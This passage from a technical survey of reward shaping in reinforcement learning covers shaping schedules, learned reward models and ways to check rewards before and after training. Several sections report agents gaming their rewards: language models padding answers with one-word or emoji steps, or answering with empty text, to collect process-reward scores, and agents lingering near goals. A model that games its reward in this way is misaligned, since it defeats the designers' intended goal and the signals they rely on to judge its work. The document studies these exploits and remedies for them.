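Park and colleagues tried switching about one twelfth, one sixth and one quarter of the way through training, and also tested the opposite order at the same times. The table gives average scores over at least six runs. Three numbers in a cell are for the early, middle and late switch.

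| Task | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse | Dense only | Sparse only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 64.2 | 0 |
| Cart and pole | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 1.6, 0.4, 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Moon landing | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 | 140.8, 130.6, 142.4 | 139.7 | 142.5 |
| Playroom maze | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 | 16.1, 17.2, 17.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 |

The robot arm scored 0 when the dense reward was removed in the first quarter of training, no better than if it had never had that reward. The arm may not have learned enough by then to reach the goal without it. Removing a dense reward early to prevent bad habits therefore risks losing its benefit too.

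Switching from the sparse to the dense reward gave the best score on every task, but only with the right switching time. For the robot arm, two of the three switching times did little better than using the dense reward throughout. In the moon-landing task, the middle switching time had the worst average, with a standard deviation of 161. Choosing the best of three switching times also gives the method an advantage over the versions with only one setting.

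A sparse phase helps even an arm that never learns from the sparse reward alone, and the reason is not obvious. Park and colleagues argue that free exploration gives the agent a better starting point for the dense phase. For the arm, the benefit probably comes from varied experience rather than early successes.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, also add part of the reward late, but theirs describes something the designer wants permanently. They train robots to complete a task smoothly and with little effort. A robot that loses reward for every movement may learn to stay still before it discovers the task. They therefore start with the task reward, including any shaping for it, and later change to

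(1 − w) × task reward + w × behavior reward

where w rises from 0 to a target chosen by the designer. The change begins automatically when the task reward has stopped improving, provided it is at least 1.5 times what random actions earned.

The agent's replay buffer stores the terminal and shaping rewards separately. When w changes, the program recalculates the reward for each old step, so experience from the first phase remains useful without teaching the agent an outdated objective. This works only for algorithms that can learn from old data.

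On four robot-arm tasks with a target w of 0.25, the two-stage method raised the average success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a mobile robot that had to avoid obstacles, the rate rose from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three targets. With a target of 0.75, success on the robot-arm tasks was near zero with either method, so learning the task first did not prevent failure when the behavior reward had too much weight. Freitag and colleagues used three runs per setting.

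They also compared an instant switch with gradual ones that raised w over 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 steps, either linearly or along a smooth curve. The results were largely similar, though longer transitions did slightly better. Switching suddenly may do little harm here because the task reward remains part of the new objective. The result may not apply to fading out a misleading shaping reward, since the agent then loses reward it was earning.

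The timing of the switch mattered somewhat more. A fixed switch after 250,000 steps gave worse results than later switches, but better results than using the full reward from the start.

Changing the weights can create a new problem, as it did in one version of the mobile robot's reward. The robot normally gets 10 points for reaching its goal, whatever w is. When Freitag and colleagues included those points in the task reward, raising w to 0.5 reduced them to 5. One of the two algorithms then had trouble learning the task, because the robot could get more points by collecting only the behavior rewards. At that weight, perfect driving gives up to 0.75 points per step, so seven such steps are worth more than the goal. Keeping the goal at 10 points helps, but 14 perfect steps would still be worth more.

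### Learning from two rewards separately

A designer can also train two agents at once instead of changing one agent's reward over time. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) trains a main agent on the sparse reward and an auxiliary agent on the shaped reward. The auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the actions at first, and its share then falls steadily, usually to zero. Both agents learn from the same episodes, with a correction for actions the other agent chose. The main agent can therefore learn from the auxiliary agent's successes without ever receiving a shaping reward.

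They tested this in μRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. The agents had three separate tasks:

- **Attack:** The sparse reward is 1 for each valid attack. The shaped reward adds the decrease in distance to the enemy base.
- **Build units:** The sparse reward is 1 for each combat unit. The shaped reward is 7 per unit and 1 each for constructing a building, harvesting a resource or returning one to base.
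- **Defeat the enemy:** The sparse reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward includes 5 for a win, 7 for each combat unit and smaller amounts for other useful actions.

In the last task, one combat unit earns more reward than winning. In one recorded game, an agent trained on the shaped reward had built up its forces but still hadn't won by time step 6,000. An agent trained with action guidance was about to win at step 440.

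The table gives the average sparse reward over ten runs. The auxiliary agent's influence lasted 9 million steps with long guidance and 1.8 million with short guidance. In the mixed version, the auxiliary agent continued to choose half the actions. Some runs also skipped updates when a batch of experience contained no reward.

| Training | Attack | Build units | Defeat the enemy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
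| Sparse reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Long guidance | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Long guidance, skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Short guidance | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Short guidance, skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Mixed | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, skipping | 10.67 | 9.36 | 0.30 |

The unit-building task provides evidence that habits can persist. Agents trained on the shaped reward harvested all the resources before building any combat units, probably because harvesting was an easy way to earn reward. With long guidance, the main agent learned the same habit, although it was never rewarded for harvesting. With short guidance and skipping, it learned to harvest and build at the same time. In the games that Huang and Ontañón show, it had three combat units by time step 890, compared with 1,410 for an agent trained on the shaped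 reward.

But a short period of guidance was not enough for the main agent to learn to defeat the enemy. More guidance helps the main agent find the sparse reward, but also makes it more likely to copy the auxiliary agent's way of reaching that reward. So separating the rewards leaves the designer with much the same timing problem as fading the shaping reward.

### Taking the bonuses back after a success

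*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) cancels bonuses within the episode, so it doesn't need a schedule. Its agents follow written instructions in BabyAI, a grid world. An instruction might be to put a red ball next to a blue box, and a simpler subtask is to go to the red ball. One neural network detects when the agent has completed a subtask. Another learns which subtasks are relevant from what successful episodes have in common. The agent gets a bonus λ the first time it completes each relevant subtask in an episode.

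If the agent succeeds at step N, the program subtracts the bonuses from its final reward:

r_N − λ Σ γ^(t−N)

The sum covers every step t at which the agent received a bonus. As in Generalized Reward Matching, the deductions account for discounting, so a successful episode returns exactly what it would have without shaping. The agent keeps the bonuses from a failed episode. Mirchandani and colleagues could have deducted those too, but then all failures would return zero, and the agent would learn less from partial progress.

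This creates an obvious risk, because an agent can keep its bonuses by failing. To prevent it, they limit the size of the bonus:

λ < γᴴ r_H / n

H is the time limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment, and n is the number of different subtasks. Even an agent that completes every subtask and then fails gets a lower return than one that succeeds as slowly as possible.

The limit on the bonus can be very strict. In one BabyAI task, H is 128, n is 36 and γ is 0.99. The reward for succeeding at step t is 20(1 − 0.9t/128), so a success at the time limit earns 2, or 0.55 after discounting. The bonus must therefore be below about 0.015. A success at step 64 earns 5.78 after discounting, nearly 400 times that limit, so a bonus this small may provide little guidance.

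Mirchandani and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the task to raise the limit. If a room has only six relevant subtasks and the best policy never needs more than 64 steps, the limit rises to 5.78 / 6, or about 0.96. With a bonus of 0.5, which is below that limit, the best policy is still to succeed quickly. But an agent early in training that needs more than 100 steps to succeed gets a higher return by failing. Completing a subtask every ten steps until step 60 and then failing returns 2.14, while succeeding returns 2.17 at step 100 and 2.10 at step 101.

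Even the strict limit can fail to preserve the best policy, because the proof compares failure only with guaranteed success. Suppose an agent that has not yet collected any bonuses can either collect ten, worth about 0.13 in total after discounting, or make an attempt that returns 5.78 if it succeeds, which happens one time in fifty. The attempt is worth only 0.116 on average, so the agent does better by collecting bonuses. If the low success rate comes from randomness in the environment rather than lack of skill, the bonuses have changed the best policy.

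The method learned faster than unshaped PPO on four of six BabyAI tasks, with three runs per task. It gave only a marginal gain on a task with over 1.5 million possible instructions, where the agent rarely saw the same instruction twice. On the remaining task, many instructions required little more than going to an object, so rewarding that as a subtask didn't help. The designer has to supply examples of completed subtasks. The researchers used 15,000 to train the detector, though 2,000 worked as well in one test.

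### Pairing attempts to escape dead ends

Sibling Rivalry, the method introduced in *Keeping Your Distance*, cancels part of a distance reward by comparing two attempts. It is meant to get agents out of the dead ends that distance rewards create. The agent makes two attempts from the same starting state toward the same goal, and each attempt's end point becomes a place for the other to avoid. An attempt that ends in state s gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal g. Otherwise its reward is

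min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, x)]

where x is the end point of the other attempt and d is the distance.

In the earlier example, the agent is two cells from its goal, behind a wall with an opening six cells to the side. One attempt ends at the wall and the other at the opening, which is eight cells from the goal if the wall is ignored. An ordinary distance reward gives these attempts −2 and −8, so the agent learns to stay at the wall. Pairing the attempts adds the distance between their endpoints, so the one that ends at the opening gets −8 + 6 = −2, the same as the ordinary reward for staying at the wall. If that attempt goes two cells farther, through the opening, it ends six cells from the goal and eight from the other attempt, so its reward is 0.

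This works for any ordinary distance measure, because the farther attempt's distance to the goal can't be more than its distance to the closer attempt plus the closer attempt's distance to the goal. The farther attempt therefore never gets less reward than the closer one would get from the ordinary distance reward.

The formula also gives the attempt that ended at the wall a reward of 0, which would encourage the agent to stay there. The algorithm therefore leaves the closer attempt out of training unless it reached the goal or ended within a set distance of the other attempt. Reducing this distance leads to more exploration.

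The distance terms disappear as the agent improves, so no schedule is needed to remove them. If one attempt reaches the goal and the other fails, the point the failed attempt should avoid is the goal itself. Its two distances then cancel, and it gets 0, as it would with the sparse reward.

The researchers tested the method with PPO in two mazes, one for a moving point and one for a simulated four-legged robot. The method found the goal in all five runs in each maze, while PPO with an ordinary distance reward never did. Hindsight Experience Replay succeeded in only one of five runs in the point maze, and agents trained with a curiosity bonus also rarely found the goals.

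The agent has to complete both attempts before it can learn from either, and it discards many of those that end closer to the goal. The designer must also be able to set the goal and the starting state, although the method still worked when the two starting states differed. Setting them is easy in a simulator but can take a lot of work with a real robot, where someone may have to put everything back in place before the second attempt.

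## What happens when the dense reward is learned from data?

A hand-written shaping reward needs a measure of progress, and many tasks lack a convenient one. A robot that sees a kitchen through a camera can't directly measure how far the microwave door is open, and there is no simple formula for whether a line of algebra leads toward the answer. Designers therefore often train a model to score progress, using expert videos, human or machine judgments, or the agent's own successes and failures.

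Learning the dense reward from data saves the designer work but adds a source of error. The reward model is accurate, at best, in situations like those in its training data, and an agent that is still learning soon reaches others. Because the agent looks for high rewards, it also tends to reach states that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar states are equally good, and the model's scores for them are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The state with the highest score is then typically overrated by about 0.32, and an agent that maximizes the score will head for that state.

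### Preferences between images

One way to limit the damage is to use the learned scores only as a potential, because a potential can be wrong without changing the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* does this for simulated robot arms. The program picks random pairs of camera images from the agent's own experience and asks a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, which image is closer to a goal described in words. A second network then learns a score r for each image, chosen so that the formula

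P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

fits the answers. The potential squeezes this score into the range from 0 to 0.9:

Φ = 0.9 / (1 + e^−r)

For example, if image A has a score of 1 and image B a score of 0, the formula predicts that the vision-language model prefers A 73% of the time. Their potentials are 0.66 and 0.45, so with γ = 0.99 a step from B to A earns a shaping reward of about 0.20. Potentials are capped at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, so a step that ends the episode at the goal always earns at least 0.1 in total. As training continues, the program collects more preferences, updates the potential, and recalculates the shaping rewards of all the steps in the agent's memory.

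Müller and Kudenko compared four rewards on seven tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave, with five runs each. The sparse reward was 1 at each step when the object was in its goal position. The hand-designed dense reward used the exact positions of the gripper and the object. The directly learned reward, from the earlier method RL-VLM-F, added the learned score itself to the sparse reward at every step. The fourth reward added potential-based shaping to the sparse reward.

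With the sparse reward, agents that found the goal by chance quickly learned the task, but many never found it. The potential improved on the sparse reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly in two. The directly learned reward helped about as much with the window and the microwave, but it prevented agents from learning good policies for the button, the stove burner and the light switch. Agents generally learned faster with the hand-designed reward than with the potential, which had to be learned during training, but they learned the button task faster with the potential.

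A learned potential and a directly learned reward can contain the same mistakes, but those mistakes affect the agent's total reward differently. Suppose the model wrongly gives a score of 0.8 to a gripper that hovers beside the button. If the score is used as a direct reward, the agent receives 0.8 at every step it hovers there. If it is used as a potential, the agent receives about 0.8 once, on arrival, and then loses 0.008 for each step the gripper stays there.

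This tolerance for mistakes matters because the vision-language models were small and often wrong. On test images, they picked the right image in 70% to 75% of pairs for the microwave and the burner, but only 48% to 49% for the drawer and the door, which is no better than always picking the second image. One of the models chose the second image in at least 80% of pairs. Since the program shows the images in random order, this bias favors no particular image and mostly makes the potential flatter. Shaping helped least on the drawer and door tasks.

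In another test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with labels of a chosen accuracy and ran the door task 20 times at each accuracy level. Labels that were wrong more often than right slowed the agent at first. But even when every label was wrong, so that the potential led away from the goal, agents still learned the task and eventually did better than those trained with the sparse reward alone. The misleading potential may have made them explore more widely. Agents learned reliably faster once label accuracy reached about 60%.

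### Learning from success and failure

A designer with only a success signal can learn a dense reward from it. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, trained a reward model to rank the agent's past episodes in the same order as the sparse reward, then trained the agent on the model's rewards. They proved that when actions have no random effects, two rewards that rank all possible episodes in the same order have the same optimal policies.

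The condition about randomness is necessary. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 1.5 under one reward and 0, 1 and 10 under another. Both rewards rank the outcomes in the same order. But a gamble with equal chances of the worst and best outcomes is worth 0.75 under the first reward and 5 under the second, so it is better than a guaranteed middle outcome only under the second.

A more recent method keeps the success reward and adds a learned one to it. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, reward an agent for doing what it did in successful episodes and penalize it for doing what it did in failed ones. The combined reward is

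R' = R + λ clip[log(w⁺ / w⁻)]

Here w⁺ is the share of successful episodes in which the agent took this action in this state at this point in the episode, and w⁻ is the same share for failed episodes. If an action occurred in 40% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. If the shares were swapped, it would be about −1.39. The clip keeps the result between −β and β, and any action that has never occurred in a successful episode gets −β.

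A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so a robot can't count states this way. Instead, a classifier estimates the probability f that a state and action come from a successful episode, and f / (1 − f) replaces w⁺ / w⁻. With f = 0.8, the ratio is again 4.

The method has two protections against exploitation. The clip limits how much the agent can gain from one overconfident score. The classifier also keeps learning from new episodes, so if the agent finds a way to look successful without succeeding, the success signal marks that episode as a failure and the classifier learns to score such behavior lower.

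Tsao and colleagues also prove that, with exact counts and no random effects, any policy that maximizes the combined reward maximizes the success reward too. This is because a failed episode gets the lowest possible shaping reward, −λβ, at every step after the last one it shares with an earlier success. The agent could instead have repeated the rest of that success, earning at least as much shaping reward at each step plus the success reward. If the failed episode shares no step with a success, it gets −λβ at every step, and any successful episode earns more.

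This argument fails when actions have random effects. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, but A failed the only time the agent tried it. A then gets the lowest shaping reward, which can outweigh its higher success rate. The experiments also depart from the theorem by using one classifier for all steps of an episode. The agent could therefore earn reward repeatedly by lingering in a state typical of successes, until the classifier has seen enough failures of this kind.

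In practice, the final policies were still good at the task. Tsao and colleagues mainly improved robot policies that already worked some of the time, and they did three runs per setting in simulation. On 16 kitchen tasks, success rates rose above 80%, and the policies learned faster than with the success reward alone or with other learned rewards, including the ranking method of Memarian and colleagues. A version that kept the initial successes as fixed examples and treated all new episodes as failures also did worse. They also tested π0, a large robot-control model that started with success rates of 10% to 30% on four tasks. The method halved the steps it needed to reach 90%.

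On a real robot arm, the method raised the success rate above 80% in three tasks: putting a toy corn cob in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the success reward alone, the arm didn't improve on the first two.

The method needs some successes to learn from. If every episode so far has failed, every action gets −β, so the shaping reward doesn't favor any action over another. Starting with demonstrations or a policy that occasionally succeeds solves this problem. In two tasks where agents learned from scratch with 200 demonstrations, success visitation matching beat the success reward alone but did no better than GAIL, an older method that imitates demonstrations and ignores the success signal.

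### Stages from expert videos

Demonstrations can also show what the stages of a task are. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, start with 30 expert videos of a task. A vision-language model divides each video into stages, such as approaching, grasping and moving an object. One network then learns to recognize the current stage from recent images, and another learns to estimate the progress within it. During training, the agent receives

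R' = (k + p) / K

at each step, where K is the number of stages, k is the number already completed and p is the progress within the current one, from 0 to 1. A successful step gets 1. In a task with four stages, an agent halfway through the third earns (2 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.625.

Expert videos contain few mistakes, so the networks have little experience of what a clumsy beginner does. Yang and colleagues add three checks to keep the agent from profiting from this:

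- A separate network tries to reconstruct the recent images. It does this badly when they look unlike the experts' images, and a large error resets the stage to the first one.
- As the robot moves away from familiar situations, the progress estimate relies increasingly on the most similar expert example. Beyond a set distance, progress counts as 0.
- In tasks that involve grasping, the stage can move past the grasp only if another network judges the grip to be stable.

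Without the grasp check, the reward moved on to the next stage before the robot had a firm grip, and the robot often went to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

The table shows success rates on three tasks with a cube, using the best saved version of each policy.

| Reward | Pull | Push | Pick up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Similarity to a goal image (LIV) | 5.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
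| Stages and progress | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |
| Hand-designed | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

The learned reward worked as well as the hand-designed one for pulling and pushing but much less well for picking up. Across all 14 tasks, it did better than two rewards based on image similarity. For real robots, Yang and colleagues tested only the scores and didn't train a policy. Their model gave low scores to videos of failures, such as a robot dropping an object, while the similarity-based rewards stayed high.

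The checks make the scores harder to exploit, but the agent still collects the score itself at every step rather than the change in score, so the policy-invariance theorem doesn't apply. In a task with four stages, waiting at 90% of the last one earns 0.975 per step. Two such steps are worth more than finishing if success ends the episode, but finishing is better if the episode continues and every later step earns 1. The checks also discourage good solutions that look different from the experts'. The method suits tasks whose stages always come in the same order.

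### Scoring a language model's reasoning

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the usual terminal reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an episode is one complete response. Each action adds a piece of text to the end of the state, so transitions are deterministic. The discount factor is usually 1.

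A process reward model supplies the dense part by scoring each step of the written reasoning. Its training data may come from people who mark individual steps as right or wrong, or from a cheaper automatic procedure. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and labeled the latest step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. They then trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on

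5 × (1 if the answer is correct) + the sum of the step scores

along with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The model learned to pad its answers. In one example, it solved a problem in five steps with scores between 0.93 and 0.98, then kept adding steps of a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave these steps low but positive scores, such as 0.12 or 0.20. At 0.15 each, 34 empty steps are worth more than a correct answer. The example's total was 146. Adding empty steps is a reward loop, like the bicycle riding in circles.

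Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scored 0.95 receives 0 and an empty step that scored 0.15 receives −0.35, so adding empty steps no longer raises the total reward.

The second remedy, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. If an answer has steps with scores c₁ to c₄, the rewards are

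(c₁ − c₂) + (c₂ − c₃) + c₃ + 0 = c₁

The last step gets no step reward because the final answer already provides a reward. The total step reward equals the first step's score, however many steps the model adds.

The table shows how often the small model solved problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, when it always chose the most likely next word.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
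| --- | --- |
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance got much worse later. Both remedies prevented this collapse, but the best result was less than one percentage point better than training on correct answers alone. So in this experiment the remedies mostly removed the harm the step scores had caused.

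Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves a different term after cancellation. Potential-based shaping leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the problem, whereas Delta leaves the score of the first step, which the language model writes. Training therefore still rewards openings that score well. With the weights above, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, because the first step adds at most 1. But a less accurate policy can still earn more on average. A policy that is right 45% of the time with opening scores of 0.98 averages 3.23, while one that is right 50% of the time with opening scores of 0.3 averages 2.8.

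### The weakest step instead of the sum

Adding up step scores rewards length and can also reward the wrong steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with the minimum, on the grounds that a solution is only as good as its worst step. The table compares the credit each step gets in a four-step answer whose third step is wrong.

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Minimum form |
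| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

With the sum, the opening steps get a large amount of positive credit, and even the wrong step gets a small amount. With the minimum, every step up to the mistake gets the mistake's score, and later steps get no credit. Padding with good-looking steps doesn't help because it can't raise the minimum.

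Cheng and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on five sets of competition problems. When they summed the per-step rewards, training collapsed after 25 updates, whether or not they also rewarded correct final answers. The model had learned to write introductory thoughts, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it might make mistakes. By the 80th update, its average test score had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

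With the minimum form, training on step scores alone did about as well as training on correct answers alone, and reached the same accuracy on MATH problems with about 30% as many updates. The paper reports an average of 49.3 for step scores and 48.3 for correct answers, but the five scores behind the 49.3 also average 48.3.

The minimum form removes the incentive to write more steps but creates an incentive to write fewer, since each added step can lower the minimum. After about 270 updates, the model trained on step scores alone began to answer problems with an empty response or an irrelevant phrase such as a thank-you. The process reward model scored these responses highly because it processes text from left to right, so its scores can't account for the fact that nothing follows. This happened in every experiment that used step scores alone.

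Checking the final answer for just a tenth of the problems prevented it. That version also had the highest average test score, 53.3, but nearly all of its lead came from one test, where it scored 82.5 and the other two versions scored 60.

Even with checked answers, training could be unstable. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores for another 7-billion-parameter model, it began to produce long, repetitive but correct answers. The answer checker accepted them, the process reward model did not penalize the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

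Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that each added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit. They recommend developing shaping and protection against exploitation together.

### How often step scores misrank answers

The remedies described so far reduce particular exploits. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods from the theory of safe shaping. Generalized Reward Matching takes bonuses back within the episode, and ADOPS adjusts only the bonuses that would change which choice is best.

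Forbes and colleagues tested the corrections on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 answers to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Each line of reasoning is labeled 1 if good and −1 if poor, and each final answer is marked right or wrong. For every question, they added up the rewards for each answer and found the highest total. A reward misranks a correct answer if its total is below the highest, and a wrong answer if its total is the highest.

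| Reward | Correct but not highest | Wrong but highest | Misranked in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original step labels | 44.8% | 3.2% | 48.0% |
| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Generalized Reward Matching | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All percentages are shares of the whole dataset, in which 52.2% of answers are correct. Under the original labels, most errors are correct answers that rank too low. Some of these may rank below another correct answer that has more good lines, which would encourage long answers more than wrong ones. But wrong answers make up about 30% of the answers with the highest total reward. The original reward also gives the step labels a lot of weight, since one good line counts as much as a correct final answer.

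Delta almost eliminates the first kind of error but produces more of the second. It reduces the step reward to the label of the first line, so a correct answer with a good first line normally scores higher than every wrong answer to the same question. Many of the remaining errors may therefore come from questions with no correct answer in the dataset, where a wrong answer with a good first line still gets a positive total.

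Forbes and colleagues analyzed existing answers and did not train a language model on the corrected rewards. Their analysis shows which answers each reward favors, but not whether a model would learn faster or become more accurate. It also uses fixed labels, whereas a model in training would write new answers, including some that a process reward model scores wrongly. The 48% therefore doesn't predict how often training would go wrong.

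### What subtracting the average leaves

For language models, Generalized Reward Matching takes a very simple form. The program subtracts the answer's average step score from each of its steps:

F'ₜ = Fₜ − F̄

If the answer has n steps, the corrected scores add up to

(F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) − nF̄ = 0

because nF̄ is the same as the sum of the original scores. With a discount factor of 1, the total return is therefore just the reward for the final answer, however many steps the model writes and however highly they score. This explains the zeros in the table: they follow from the arithmetic and would appear with any dataset.

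The individual steps can still earn different rewards. Suppose the steps of a wrong answer score 1, 1, −1 and 1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives corrected scores of 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. An algorithm that credits each step with the rewards from that step onward computes credits of 0, −0.5, −1 and 0.5. The bad step gets the least credit, even though the answer's total reward is zero. An algorithm that uses only the total for each answer, such as standard GRPO, gets no help from the step scores.

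The remaining step-by-step credit is less safe than the total. Suppose the model has written three steps that each score 1. If it continues with two steps that each score −1 but reach the right answer, the average is 0.2, and the return from the fourth step on is 2 × (−1.2) + 1 = −1.4. If it continues with two steps that each score 1 but end in a wrong answer, every corrected score is 0, and the return is also 0. The right answer has the higher total, 1 compared with 0, but the lower return from the fourth step on. This happens because the average depends on steps the model has yet to write, so later choices change the corrected rewards of earlier steps. The original form of Generalized Reward Matching ruled this out by never taking back a bonus before the agent had received it.

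### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

A designer can also use step scores only when the final answer provides no information. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trains with GRPO and ignores the step scores if a group of answers to the same problem includes both right and wrong ones. If all the answers are wrong, it credits each step with the scores from that step to the end of the answer, relative to the average for all the steps in the group. A high step score can therefore never outweigh a correct answer in the same group.

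Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had no correct answer in its group of sampled answers for 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems from a harder set. One pass of ordinary GRPO reduced these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%. VeriGate raised average accuracy on six tests by about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. When Agrawal and colleagues instead trained directly on a combined step score for each answer, the scores rose but the share of correct answers stayed flat.

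They also prove that the credits don't change if all the credit sums for a problem rise by the same amount or grow by the same factor. A model therefore gains nothing from a style that inflates all the sums equally. The proof doesn't cover a model that raises a single answer's sum by adding steps with positive scores, which Gao and colleagues' model learned to do.

The method also depends on step scores where they are least reliable. On MATH problems, the process reward model usually scored correct solutions high and wrong ones low. On the harder set, it also gave low scores to many correct solutions, and a group is most likely to contain no correct answer on these harder problems.

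## How can a designer check that a shaped agent pursues the intended goal?

A designer can check the reward before training by computing how much of it good and bad behavior would receive, and can check the agent after training by scoring it on the task alone. Both checks take little effort. They are worth doing because experts often write rewards whose optimal policy is not the one they intended, and because a strong agent may exploit a flaw that a weaker one never found.

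### Scoring the agent on the task alone

The program that computes the combined reward R + λF can record the task reward and the shaping reward separately. If the combined return rises during training while the success rate stays flat or falls, the agent may be pursuing the shaping reward instead of the intended goal.

Suppose the corridor agent gets a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right and first learns to walk straight to the goal. Its combined return is 2.65, of which 0.83 comes from the goal. If it then learns to step back and forth next to the goal forever, the part from the goal drops to 0, but a designer who plots only the combined return sees an improvement to 5.85.

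Potential-based shaping allows a stricter check. If terminal states have a potential of zero, the combined return minus the task return should equal −Φ(s₀) in every completed episode that starts in s₀. If the difference varies among these episodes, the program has a bug, such as a nonzero potential at the goal.

Researchers often don't separate shaping from the true reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. They found shaping in 13, including penalties for changing lanes and for not steering straight ahead. They studied eight of those 13 papers closely. None of the eight separated the two or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only three reported returns. Without returns, a reader can't tell whether a car crashes because it learned badly or because crashing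 gives it a higher return.

Scoring by the terminal reward doesn't help if that reward is a poor measure of what the designer wants. Knox and colleagues give the example of scoring a car by the fraction of the route it completes. A car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start both score 0.5 on average, but most passengers would prefer the second. Similarly, the cleaning robot's sensor gave almost the same score for hiding dirt as for removing it. In such cases, someone has to watch the agent or measure the outcome in another way. Scoring each policy by several rewards, as Vasan and colleagues did for their robot arm, can also reveal a problem.

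### Comparing behaviors with an obvious ranking

People can often easily tell which of two drives was better, even though scoring a drive is hard. Knox and colleagues therefore use a test that requires no training. They choose two behaviors that nearly everyone would rank the same way, estimate the return of each, and check that the better one has the higher return.

Their main comparison is between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. One of the rewards they tested comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

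reward = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Δd is the progress along the route in meters and Δv is the change in speed in km/h. The other terms are changes in collision damage (c, from 0 to 1), overlap with the sidewalk (s) and overlap with the other lane (o). The table gives undiscounted totals for a 1 km route, assuming the car reaches 60 km/h and is fully in the other lane when it crashes.

| | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
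| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The crash earns 501 points more than staying parked. Total damage to the car subtracts as many points as the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimeter. A fixed crash penalty would rank the crash below staying parked only if it were above 501 points, or above 5,001 on a 10 km route.

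Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine published rewards, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

The other two rewards passed this test but failed a similar one about risk. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives about 0.8 for success, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the probability of success p satisfies

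0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p ≈ 0.835. Under this reward, a car should drive even if it crashes on nearly one trip in six. None of the nine rewards demanded driving as safe as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US. Even the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes.

A large crash penalty may teach an untrained agent never to drive. To address this objection, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. The smaller penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, and the task reward stays correct.

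A designer can compare the returns for finishing and for looping next to the goal, or for a long successful route and an early failure. After training, the designer can compare learned behavior with intended behavior by taking a recorded episode, changing it just enough to remove the unwanted part, and comparing the returns of the two versions.

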